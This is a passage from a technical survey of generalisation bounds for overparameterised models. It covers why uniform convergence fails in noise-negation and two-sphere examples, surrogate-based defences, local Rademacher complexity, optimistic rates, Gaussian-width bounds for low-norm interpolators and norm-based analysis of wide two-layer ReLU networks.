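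A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase $yf(x)$. The gradient does not depend on the current weights, so the order of the examples and the batch size make no difference. The final weights on the signal and the noise are

$$w_1=\sum_{i=1}^ny_i\,(2y_iu)=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^ny_i\,\xi_i.$$

The signal contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4n\|u\|^2=4$ to the margin $yf(x)$ of every example. On training example $i$, the noise contributes

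$$y_i\langle w_2,\xi_i\rangle=\|\xi_i\|^2+\sum_{j\ne i}y_iy_j\langle\xi_j,\xi_i\rangle.$$

The first term is about 32 and appears because $w_2$ contains a copy of the example's own noise. The sum averages to zero and has a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is about 1 for $D=1{,}000n$. For a fresh example, $w_2$ contains no copy of its noise, so only a fluctuation of this size remains.

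| Example | Signal | Noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | $32\pm1$ | $36\pm1$ |
| Fresh example | 4 | $0\pm1$ | $4\pm1$ |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | $-32\pm1$ | $-28\pm1$ |

The classifier gets every training example right. It misclassifies a fresh example only if the noise contributes less than $-4$, which happens about 0.004% of the time. But if we replace every $\xi_i$ in the training set with $-\xi_i$ and keep the labels, the same classifier gets every example wrong.

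Let $S'$ be this noise-negated sample. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$. It is a bad sample only for this particular classifier.

The usual norm bound also fails here. The weights have length $6\sqrt n$ and the inputs have length about 5.7. For a ramp of width 33, which nearly all training margins exceed, the complexity term $2BX/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ is about 2.1 for every $n$. The growing norm cancels the factor $1/\sqrt n$, much as in the MNIST experiments.

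### Why excluding unusual samples does not help

$\mathcal T$ cannot simply leave out the bad samples, because it must be the same for all the classifiers and each has its own bad sample. It could leave out the bad sample $S'$ of any one classifier, since that is a single point with probability zero.

Negating the noise twice restores the original sample, so the samples come in pairs, $S$ and $S'$. The classifier trained on either member of a pair gets the other wrong. To avoid every bad combination, $\mathcal T$ would have to leave out at least one member of almost every pair. That removes about half of all samples, far more than a small $\delta$ allows.

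The formal proof uses a union bound. Draw a sample $S$ at random. Each of these four events has probability at most $\delta$:

- $S$ lies outside $\mathcal T$.
- $S'$ lies outside $\mathcal T$. This has the same probability as the first event because $S$ and $S'$ have the same distribution.
- The true error of $f_S$ is above some small $\varepsilon$.
- $f_S$ gets at least one example in $S'$ right.

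If $\delta<1/4$, then for any choice of $\mathcal T$ there is a positive probability that none of these events occurs. So $\mathcal T$ contains some $S$ and $S'$ for which $f_S$ has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$ but an error of 1 on $S'$. This pair makes the supremum at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The theorem states that for any $\varepsilon>0$ and $\delta<1/4$, if $D$ is at least a constant times the larger of $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the generalisation gap is at most $\varepsilon$, but

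$$\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}(n,\delta)\ge1-\varepsilon.$$

The same holds for the ramp loss with any width up to 1. For larger widths, Nagarajan and Kolter show that the ramp loss on the sample plus the tightest bound cannot be below $1/2$ with probability $1-\delta$.

Rademacher complexity bounds are also vacuous for this class. The expected largest gap is close to 1, so the complexity of the losses must be at least about $1/2$, which is its value for a class that can fit any labels.

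Bounds that give each function its own value, such as those based on the norm of the trained weights, have the same problem. For most training samples $S$, the value for $f_S$ must also cover its performance on $S'$. A class that depends on the observed sample could avoid this problem only if it excludes $f_{S'}$ when the learner observes $S$. Norms cannot distinguish the two functions in the linear example, because their weights, $(w_1,w_2)$ and $(w_1,-w_2)$, have the same norm. Locus Lab considers the bounds based on measured Jacobians no better in this respect, because their definition does not exclude the bad functions.

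These results are consistent with a classical theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis that a binary classification problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. Learnability in that theorem means success on every data distribution, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter study one algorithm on one simple distribution.

### Two spheres and a ReLU network

The linear example is built with more noise coordinates than training examples. To see whether ordinary training can cause the same failure without them, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to tell apart two concentric spheres. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. They trained the network on samples of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, using stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 64, until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

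The bad sample $S'$ is now built by moving each training point straight onto the other sphere and changing its label to match. Since points are uniformly distributed on both spheres and the classes are equally likely, $S'$ again has the same distribution as $S$. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$, but the network misclassified all of $S'$, even with 60,000 training points.

Plots of the decision boundary show the cause: the boundary bulges past the outer sphere near training points on the inner sphere and dips inside the inner sphere near training points on the outer one. Each training point's match on the other sphere is only 0.1 away, so it falls within the distorted region and gets the wrong label. Two random points on a unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions are about 1.4 apart, so fresh points rarely land in such a region.

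Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks behave this way in general, with a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small distortions around the training points. The distortions cover too little of the input space to affect the test error, but they are enough to make uniform convergence fail.

Other measurements suggest that real networks memorise less than the linear classifier does. The linear classifier's average margin is 36 on training examples and 4 on fresh ones, and this gap persists for any $n$ if $D/n$ stays fixed. In the networks trained on MNIST, the gap between average training and test margins shrank like $n^{-0.33}$. The gap shrank more slowly in the sphere experiment, where the bad samples still existed.

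The sphere result depends on the settings. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test points and $S'$ perfectly, so the argument no longer applied. Locus Lab adds that stopping training early or using a much larger sample can have the same effect. It argues informally, without a proof, that the distortions probably remain when the spheres are far apart but no longer reach the other class. They would then still increase the complexity term in a bound that assumes little about the data.

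A third construction shows that uniform convergence can fail without more input dimensions than training examples. It uses an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, and training changes only the output weights. For $n$ training examples, the proof needs the input dimension to grow only like $\ln n$.

### Underestimating a good classifier

Nagarajan and Kolter name two main limits of their result. Uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The theorem also covers only two-sided bounds, which cap the absolute difference between true and training error. In the linear example, a one-sided bound on $\mathrm{err}(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)$ would succeed trivially, because every function that training returns on a typical sample has a true error near zero.

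They reply that existing tools are two-sided in practice, because even PAC-Bayesian bounds, usually stated in one-sided form, come from an inequality that controls both directions. They prove that one common way of applying PAC-Bayes to a network without random perturbations gives a bound of at least about $e^{-3/2}\approx0.22$ in the linear example. That is thousands of times the true error, but does not by itself make the bound vacuous.

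Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, consider the restriction to two-sided bounds a serious weakness. In the example, a good classifier does badly on some sample, but to guarantee good accuracy, a theorem only has to rule out a bad classifier doing well on the training sample. The example thus shows that uniform convergence cannot certify that a classifier is poor, which is not what it is used for.

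They then prove a different negative result that does concern guarantees of good accuracy. It covers linear regression with noisy labels, where the algorithm returns the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. The result applies to any upper bound on the excess error (the error above the lowest possible) that depends only on the learned function, the sample size and $\delta$, is valid for a broad set of distributions, and worsens by at most a constant factor when the sample size grows by at most a factor of two. For any such bound, there are well-behaved distributions with Gaussian inputs for which the true excess error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, while for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time.

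The proof compares two situations in which the learned functions have the same distribution. In the first, every input is new. In the second, inputs come from a fixed pool of $2n$ points, and about $1.39n$ draws yield about $n$ distinct inputs. When an input appears several times, the algorithm fits the average of its labels, so adjusting the label noise in the first situation can make the two distributions match exactly.

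The true errors are very different, however. About 35% of the pool appears exactly once in the sample. On those points, the learned function reproduces one noisy label, and future examples will repeat the points with fresh noise, so the excess error is at least a constant. A valid bound must be large in this case, and because it does not distinguish the two cases, it must also be large when every input is new.

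This theorem applies to bounds proved by any method, not only uniform convergence. But it relies on noisy labels and on a bound that does not depend on the sample. A method that used the data could detect the repeated inputs, and an error estimate from held-out examples would also avoid the problem.

### When the direction of the signal is unknown

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) extended the failure to one-sided bounds, under the additional assumption that the same bound should also work if the signal pointed the other way. The reason for this assumption is that someone deriving a bound usually does not know the correct classifier in advance.

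In the linear example, training on the same labels and noise with the signal direction $u$ reversed gives a classifier with weights $(-w_1,w_2)$. On the original training set, its margins are about $-4+32=28$, so its training error is zero. On fresh examples from the original distribution, its margins are about $-4\pm1$, so it is almost always wrong. If the class must contain the classifiers learned for both directions, a one-sided uniform bound on test error minus training error must be close to 1.

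The reversed classifier fits the training set only if the memorised noise contributes more than the signal does. Glasgow and colleagues express this through the ratio

$$\kappa=\frac{n\,(\text{length of the signal})^2}{(\text{length of the noise})^2},$$

which is $4/32=1/8$ in this example. They prove that one-sided uniform convergence fails when $\kappa<1$ and the number of dimensions is large enough compared with $n$.

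Margin bounds fail for a similar reason. The two classifiers have weights of the same length, and the reversed one's training margin is 28/36, or 78%, of the good one's. A valid bound that divides a constant by the margin must be about 1 for the reversed classifier, so it can't fall below about 0.78 for the good one. Dividing by the square of the margin lowers this limit to 0.60, still far above the good classifier's true error of 0.004%.

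Glasgow and colleagues use a different kind of margin argument that does work. They prove that any classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum must contain enough of the signal. In high dimensions, the memorised noise hardly affects fresh examples, so even a small signal component gives low test error. This guarantee covers only classifiers with nearly the maximum margin, and one with half the maximum may do no better than guessing.

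They prove similar results for a two-layer network whose activation is $\max\{z,0\}^h$ with $1<h<2$. For ordinary ReLUs, where $h=1$, there is no value of $\kappa$ at which uniform convergence fails but their guarantee holds. They leave open whether gradient descent finds networks with nearly the maximum margin.

### Applying uniform convergence to a surrogate

Setting $w_2=0$ in the linear example leaves a classifier with few parameters, no errors and a good uniform convergence bound. Uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original classifier. But fresh noise is independent of $w_2$, so we can compare the two classifiers directly, and their true errors differ by only 0.004 percentage points.

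Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turned this idea into a general method. They choose a surrogate $g$, which may depend on the training data, and split the expected generalisation gap of $f$ into three parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{err}(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{err}(f)-\mathrm{err}(g)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{err}(g)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(g)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(g)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)\big].$$

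Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part, on the class of possible surrogates. Other arguments handle the rest.

One way to build a surrogate is to discard part of the training data. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the learned classifier is right everywhere except on the bitwise complements of its training inputs. With 1,000 training examples, its true error is at most $1{,}000/2^{100}$. The complements are as likely to be drawn as the original sample, and the classifier gets all of them wrong, so uniform convergence fails here as well.

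For every prediction, the surrogate replaces the first $k$ bits of each training input with new random bits and retrains. This does not change the distribution of the data, so the surrogate has the same true error as the original on average. But it errs on the complement of a training input only if the new bits match the ones they replaced, which has probability about $2^{-k}$. The bound of Negrea and colleagues limits the gap to 15 for $k=10$, which is vacuous, but to 0.014 for $k=20$.

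Uniform convergence still fails if the surrogate discards no information, because the surrogate then equals $f$. If it discards all information, the surrogate class has only one member and uniform convergence is trivial, but the third part then contains the entire gap we wanted to explain.

Negrea and colleagues also apply the method to linear regression with noisy labels. Their surrogate fits the same inputs with the label noise removed. It is used only in the proof, because removing the noise requires knowing the correct function. They originally claimed a result under weaker conditions than those of an earlier direct analysis by Bartlett, Long and colleagues, but adopted that analysis's conditions after Alexander Tsigler found an error. Their bound now essentially matches the earlier one. The example shows that uniform convergence can be used in such a proof, but it gives no stronger guarantee.

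### Uniform convergence bounds since 2019

Nagarajan and Kolter's result refutes the idea that finding the right restricted class must always be enough. Some readers also take it as the end of the attempt to explain deep learning through uniform convergence, but the proofs cover only specially built problems. That uniform convergence fails in the same way for networks trained on photographs is still a conjecture. Lei and Xie's bound, which stays below 1 for wide two-layer networks on two image tasks, is itself a uniform convergence bound.

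Researchers continue to work both with and without uniform convergence. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) acknowledges the limits of uniform convergence and uses algorithmic stability instead, but notes that the usual stability bounds can also be vacuous for interpolators. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) derives a bound from the path that training takes and describes it as a uniform convergence bound.

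*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) proves a bound for all networks whose weights lie within distance $R$ of their initial values. If perturbations of the weights up to size $\tau$ barely change the outputs of these networks, the bound on the gap is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{R^2h\ln(4Lh)/\tau^2+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

where $h$ is the largest dimension of any weight matrix. For five layers, $h=1{,}000$, 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 1.8 when $R=\tau$. It falls below 1 only if $R$ is less than about $0.56\,\tau$, so the network must tolerate perturbations nearly twice as large as the distance its weights moved in training.

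## Counting only functions with low error

In the noise-negation example, uniform convergence fails because the class contains a function that gets the observed sample entirely wrong. A learner with zero training error doesn't output that function, so it doesn't need a guarantee for it. We can therefore restrict the supremum to functions with low error.

The training error also estimates the true error more precisely when the true error is low. For a fixed classifier with true error $p$, the training error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 50,000 examples, this is 0.0022 for $p=0.5$ and 0.0004 for $p=0.01$. The standard theorem does not account for this difference, so its bound on the gap generally shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

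### Local Rademacher complexity

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, compute the complexity only over functions whose losses have small variance. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most $\mathrm{err}(f)$, so we can restrict the error instead. Let $\psi(r)$ be an upper bound on the complexity of the losses of all $f$ with $\mathrm{err}(f)\le r$. The theorem requires that $\psi(r)$ never decreases and that $\psi(r)/\sqrt r$ never increases as $r$ grows. The fixed-point equation

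$$\psi(r^*)=r^*$$

then has exactly one positive solution, the critical radius $r^*$. For any $K>1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\frac K{K-1}\,\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)+704\,K\,r^*+\frac{(11+26K)\ln(1/\delta)}n.$$

The factor in front of the training error is above 1, but it has no effect if the training error is zero, and $K$ can then be as close to 1 as we like.

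The equation has an informal explanation. Suppose $f$ has zero training error and we know that its true error is at most $r$. Then the gap between the two errors, which here equals the true error, is at most about $\psi(r)$. If $\psi(r)<r$, then $f$ belongs to a smaller set, and we can repeat the step with $\psi(r)$ in place of $r$. For $\psi(r)=\sqrt{0.001\,r}$, starting from $r=1$, the successive bounds are 1, 0.032, 0.0056, 0.0024, 0.0015 and so on, approaching the fixed point of 0.001.

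To handle all radii at once, the proof scales down every loss function with a large variance until the variance is at most $r$. It then applies Talagrand's inequality, a relative of McDiarmid's inequality whose error term shrinks with the variance, and scales the functions back up.

One-sided thresholds show how the rate improves. Let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, with labels that switch from $-1$ to $+1$ at $1/2$. A cut-off at distance $t$ from $1/2$ has error $t$, and its mistakes are the points in between. As the cut-off moves away from $1/2$, the sum of the random signs over its mistakes is a random walk with one step per sample point. Within distance $r$ there are about $nr$ points on each side, and the highest value that either walk reaches averages about $1.13\sqrt{nr}$. Dividing by $n$ gives $\psi(r)\approx1.13\sqrt{r/n}$, and the fixed-point equation gives

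$$r^*\approx\frac{1.3}n.$$

The complexity of the losses over the whole class is about $0.8/\sqrt n$. For 50,000 examples, that is 0.0036, while $r^*$ is 0.000025.

The large constants cancel this advantage for moderate samples. For a threshold with zero training error and $\delta=0.01$, the local bound is 0.021 and the ordinary one 0.014. The local bound is smaller only above about 120,000 examples. A second version of the theorem reduces the constant 704 to 6, but computes the complexity over a somewhat larger class.

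For a class with VC dimension $d$, the critical radius is of order $d\ln(n/d)/n$, compared with $\sqrt{d/n}$ for the ordinary bound. If $d=100$ and $n=50{,}000$, these are 0.012 and 0.045, ignoring constants. With ten times as much data, the critical radius shrinks by a factor of about 7 and the ordinary bound by a factor of about 3.

Noisy labels can bring back the slow rate. If the lowest error in the class is $L^*>0$, the error of the function with the lowest training error may exceed $L^*$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{L^*r^*}+r^*$. For some losses, we can avoid this by measuring each function's distance from the best function in the class. This requires the variance of the difference between their losses to be at most a constant times the excess error, which is true of the squared loss on a bounded convex class.

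Bartlett and colleagues apply this to kernel regression, which fits a linear function of norm at most 1 to a possibly infinite list of features. Let $\hat\lambda_1\ge\hat\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between examples, divided by $n$. Up to a constant, the critical radius is at most

$$\min_{0\le h\le n}\Big(\frac hn+\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i>h}\hat\lambda_i}\Big).$$

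With $h=0$, this is of order $1/\sqrt n$. If each eigenvalue is half the previous one, a larger $h$ reduces it to order $(\log n)/n$. For $\hat\lambda_i=2^{-i}$ and 50,000 examples, it falls from 0.0045 to 0.0003.

### Interpolators with high error

Localisation does not help an unrestricted network. A large enough network can give the correct label everywhere except in tiny neighbourhoods around any training points we choose. We can make these neighbourhoods small enough that its true error is below any $r>0$, so the local class contains such a network at every radius. For each draw of the signs, we can choose the network that is wrong exactly on the training points with $\sigma_i=+1$. These are half the training points on average, so the local complexity is $1/2$ at every radius. The critical radius is then at least $1/2$, and the bound is above 352.

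Better constants would not solve the problem, because the class also contains interpolators with a true error close to 1, as in the earlier example with a pool of images. A bound that uses only the training error must therefore be close to 1 for every interpolator, including those with a low true error.

Bad interpolators can even be typical. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied linear classifiers on two kinds of Gaussian data, with many more dimensions than examples and a signal of fixed strength. They proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of the interpolators have almost the same true error, which approaches that of guessing as the number of dimensions per example grows. In their numerical comparisons, gradient descent did better than the typical interpolator. They also showed that an earlier analysis, which had concluded that good interpolators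 are abundant, implicitly assumed a signal that grows stronger with the dimension.

Low training error therefore has to be combined with another restriction, such as a limit on the norm.

### Optimistic rates

Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) proved a bound with this combination in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*. They assume that the loss is non-negative and that its slope is $H$-Lipschitz, so the loss has no corners. The slope at any point is then at most $\sqrt{4H\cdot\text{loss}}$. If it were steeper, the loss would drop below zero before it could level off.

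The contraction lemma uses the steepest slope anywhere. For functions with training loss at most $r$, however, the typical slope is only of order $\sqrt{Hr}$, so the complexity of their losses is about $\sqrt{Hr}\,\mathfrak R$. Here $\mathfrak R$ is the largest empirical complexity of the class on any sample of size $n$. The fixed-point equation $r=\sqrt{Hr}\,\mathfrak R$ has the solution $r^*=H\mathfrak R^2$. With high probability, every $f$ in the class then satisfies

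$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)+\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{H\,\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)}\;\mathfrak R+H\,\mathfrak R^2\Big)$$

plus smaller terms for the failure probability. The first complexity term vanishes as the training loss goes to zero. Since $\mathfrak R$ is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, what remains is of order $1/n$. Linear functions with $B=10$ on 50,000 inputs of length 1 have a complexity of at most 0.045, whose square is 0.002.

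The rate depends on how smooth the loss is. Suppose every input is one of $2n$ perpendicular unit vectors, all equally likely, and each has its own label of $+1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$. A linear function of norm $\sqrt2$ fits all the labels. A sample of $n$ examples leaves at least half of the labels unseen, and a learner can only guess those, so its absolute error is at least $1/(2\sqrt n)$ on average. Under the squared loss, predicting 0 for an unseen input gives an error of only $1/n$.

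Squaring the complexity helps only if it is below 1. The complexity term of the spectrally normalised bound was at least 20 for 50,000 examples, so squaring it would make the bound worse. The constants are also large. For linear functions and the squared loss, the proof gives a coefficient of about $200{,}000\ln^3n$, or 250 million for 50,000 examples.

### Interpolators with small norm in noisy regression

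Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, tested the combination on a case of benign overfitting, where a model fits noise exactly and still predicts well. The task is linear regression, and $\mathrm{err}$ now stands for expected squared error. Each input has a few signal coordinates with variance 1 and $D$ junk coordinates with variance $\lambda/D$, all Gaussian. The label is a linear function $w^*$ of the signal plus noise of variance $v$, so no predictor has an expected error below $v$. The algorithm returns the interpolator $\hat w$ with the smallest norm.

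For very large $D$, the junk parts of different examples are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $\lambda$. Fitting a residual $e_i$ with the junk coordinates therefore adds $e_i^2/\lambda$ to the squared norm. Minimising the total norm means minimising

$$\|w_{\text{signal}}\|^2+\frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^ne_i^2,$$

which is ridge regression on the signal alone, a standard method that penalises large weights. As in the noise-negation example, what the model memorises hardly affects fresh examples. If $\lambda/n$ goes to zero, the error of $\hat w$ approaches $v$, the lowest possible value.

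A two-sided bound over a norm ball fails here. Memorising the noise gives $\hat w$ a squared norm of about $vn/\lambda$. In some direction, the sample variance differs from the true variance by about $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. A weight vector of the same norm in that direction has a gap of order $v\sqrt{n/\lambda}$, which goes to infinity. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro expect the one-sided gap to grow as well, but did not prove it. The two-sided bound still fails when the class is restricted to the functions that the algorithm returns. They show, by negating the junk coordinates, that the tightest such bound is at least $3v$.

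The result changes if the supremum covers only weight vectors with zero training error. For any $\alpha\ge1$, the worst interpolator with norm at most $\alpha\|\hat w\|$ has an expected error that approaches

$$\alpha^2v.$$

Any other interpolator is $\hat w+u$, where $u$ outputs zero on every training input. The vectors $u$ and $\hat w$ are perpendicular, so $\|u\|^2$ is at most $(\alpha^2-1)\|\hat w\|^2\approx(\alpha^2-1)vn/\lambda$. The sample constrains the signal directions well, so a vector $u$ of length 1 can change the predictions on new examples by at most about $\lambda/n$ in mean square. Multiplying these two bounds gives $(\alpha^2-1)v$, and adding the error $v$ of $\hat w$ gives $\alpha^2v$.

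An interpolator with a norm 10% above the minimum thus has an error of at most $1.21v$ in the limit. This bound is useful because practical algorithms rarely find the exact minimum. In this problem, neither a small norm nor zero training error is enough on its own.

The class in this supremum depends on the sample, which the definition of uniform convergence in the first section does not allow. But theorists have used this weaker form for noiseless problems since the work of Vapnik and Valiant in the early 1980s.

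### The Gaussian-width bound

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro conjectured that, in quite general settings, interpolators with norm at most $B$ have error at most $B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2/n$, up to a vanishing term. The coefficient must be exactly 1 to show that the overfitting is benign, because with a coefficient of 2 the bound for $\hat w$ would approach $2v$.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and extended it to any compact set $\mathcal K$ of weight vectors. They measure the size of a set $A$ by its Gaussian width, the expectation of $\sup_{a\in A}|\langle a,g\rangle|$ for a vector $g$ of independent standard Gaussian values. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. We split it into $\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2$, where $\Sigma_1$ covers a few directions with large variance and $\Sigma_2$ covers the rest.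 With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ in $\mathcal K$ with zero training error satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(w)\le\frac{1+\beta}n\Big[W+\big(\rho+\|\Sigma_2^{1/2}w^*\|\big)\sqrt{2\ln(32/\delta)}\Big]^2,$$

where $W$ is the Gaussian width of the set $\Sigma_2^{1/2}\mathcal K$ and $\rho$ is the length of its longest vector. The correction $\beta$ is a constant times $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}+\sqrt{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_1)/n}$ and must be at most 1.

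The leading term, $W^2/n$, is a squared Rademacher complexity. A signed sum of $n$ Gaussian inputs is Gaussian, so without a split, a norm ball has complexity exactly $W/\sqrt n$. The bound therefore has the form of an optimistic rate at zero training error, but with a coefficient close to 1 rather than in the millions.

The proof depends on the Gaussian minimax theorem, which Gordon proved in 1985. Without a split, let $u=\Sigma^{1/2}(w-w^*)$, so that $\mathrm{err}(w)=v+\|u\|^2$. Zero training error means that $Zu=\xi$, where $Z$ is an $n$-row matrix of independent standard Gaussian values and $\xi$ is the label noise. These are $n$ equations in a random matrix, which makes the worst $u$ hard to find. The theorem lets us replace the matrix with two independent Gaussian vectors, $G$ with $n$ entries and $g$ with one entry per input coordinate. The $n$ equations then become a single inequality,

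$$\big\|\,\|u\|\,G-\xi\,\big\|\le\langle g,u\rangle.$$

The entries of $G$ have variance 1 and those of $\xi$ have variance $v$, so the squared left-hand side is close to $n(\|u\|^2+v)$, which is $n$ times the error. The error is therefore at most about $\langle g,u\rangle^2/n$, and taking the supremum over $u$ gives a bound in terms of the Gaussian width.

For the ball $\|w\|\le B$, the bound becomes about $B^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)/n$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)$ is the total variance in the directions of $\Sigma_2$. To apply it to $\hat w$, Koehler and colleagues also prove that the norm of $\hat w$ is at most about $\|w^*\|+\sqrt{vn/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)}$. Substituting this for $B$ gives

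$$\mathrm{err}(\hat w)\lesssim\Big(\sqrt v+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)}n}\Big)^2.$$

The error approaches $v$ if some choice of split satisfies three conditions as $n$ grows:

- $\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_1)/n\to0$, so there are few directions with large variance.
- $\|w^*\|\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)/n}\to0$, so the remaining directions have little total variance.
- $n/R(\Sigma_2)\to0$, where $R(\Sigma_2)=\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)^2/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2^2)$ is the number of remaining directions if all have equal variance, and smaller otherwise.

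In the junk-coordinate example, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)=\lambda$ and $R(\Sigma_2)=D$, so $\lambda$ must be much smaller than $n$, and $D$ must be much larger than $n$. The conditions slightly extend those that Bartlett, Long and colleagues found in 2020 by analysing $\hat w$ directly.

This does not contradict Bartlett and Long's theorem in the previous section, because Koehler and colleagues rely on the training error being zero and bound the error itself instead of the excess error.

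The result is mainly about the limit of large samples. The proof allows the constant in $\beta$ to be as large as 66. With that value and $\delta=0.01$, the theorem applies only with more than 20,000 examples, even if $\Sigma_1$ is zero. With 50,000 examples, it applies only if $\Sigma_1$ has rank at most 1.

### Beyond interpolation, Gaussian data and linear models

Later work first relaxed the requirement of zero training error. In *Optimistic Rates*, Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021) proved a bound for Gaussian linear regression that holds at any training error and has no hidden constants or logarithmic factors. The bound also recovers some classical guarantees for ridge regression and the LASSO, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values.

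Other extensions cover more loss functions. *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) includes the absolute error and the hinge loss, which is common in classification. These losses have corners, so the training loss controls a smoothed version of the loss on new data. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) requires only that the square root of the loss has a bounded slope. Every smooth non-negative loss meets this condition because of the slope inequality behind the optimistic rates.

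Dropping the assumption of Gaussian inputs is harder. Koehler and colleagues expected their bound to hold for other inputs too, but did not prove it. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved benign overfitting for inputs with independent coordinates whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian ones. Their theorem covers interpolators that minimise the $\ell_p$ norm, $(\sum_j|w_j|^p)^{1/p}$, for any $p>1$. These norms matter because the optimiser affects which solution training finds; Adam, for example, favours a small $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest absolute weight) in some settings. However, the theorem covers only minimum-norm interpolators, whereas the Gaussian-width bound covers every interpolator of low norm.

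The required number of noise-fitting coordinates grows quickly as $p$ approaches 1. It must be much larger than $n$ for $p\ge2$, $n^{1.5}$ for $p=1.5$ and $n^{5.5}$ for $p=1.1$. At $p=1$, the result can fail. Koehler and colleagues showed that the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights can overfit benignly on Gaussian data if the number of coordinates grows faster than exponentially with $n$. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the excess error can grow at least like $v\ln n$ when each coordinate is either $+c$ or $-c$, so the earlier result for $p=1$ depends on the Gaussian assumption.

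*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that benign overfitting cannot occur in most practical settings for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Koehler and colleagues describe uniform convergence of interpolators for deep networks as an open challenge. The regression proofs rely on an explicit description of the interpolators and on bounds with a leading coefficient of 1, and the known norm bounds for deep networks are not nearly that precise.

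## Complexity of what the training algorithm can reach

The bounds for interpolators of small norm rely on an explicit description of every function that fits the data, and we lack such a description for deep networks. But for very wide two-layer networks, theorists can work out which interpolator gradient descent finds and how far the weights move to reach it.

### Wide networks near their initial weights

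Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with $m$ hidden units and inputs of Euclidean norm 1. Gradient descent on the squared error trains the incoming weights from small random values, while the outgoing weights stay fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$.

If $m$ is large enough, each unit moves so little that it stays active on almost the same inputs throughout training. The output is then nearly a linear function of the weights, and the network behaves like a kernel method, which fits a linear function to a fixed list of features. Here the features of an input are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. For two inputs at an angle $\theta_{ij}$, the inner product of their features approaches

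$$H_{ij}=\langle x_i,x_j\rangle\,\frac{\pi-\theta_{ij}}{2\pi}$$

as the width grows. The fraction is the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs.

In a linear problem, gradient descent converges to the nearest weights that fit the data. With $y$ as the vector of training labels, their Frobenius distance from the initial weights is about $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$. The networks within distance $B$ of the start have Rademacher complexity of about $B/\sqrt{2n}$, which is the bound for linear functions with $X=1/\sqrt2$, because each input activates half the units. Since the training error is zero, the theorem gives

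$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}n}$$

plus a smaller term that depends on $n$, $\delta$ and the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. The width does not appear, and anyone can compute the main term from the training data before training a network.

Suppose there are only two training images, with an inner product of 0.99. If they have the same label, $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ is 1.4. If they have opposite labels, it is 8.6, so the weights must move six times as far to separate two nearly identical images.

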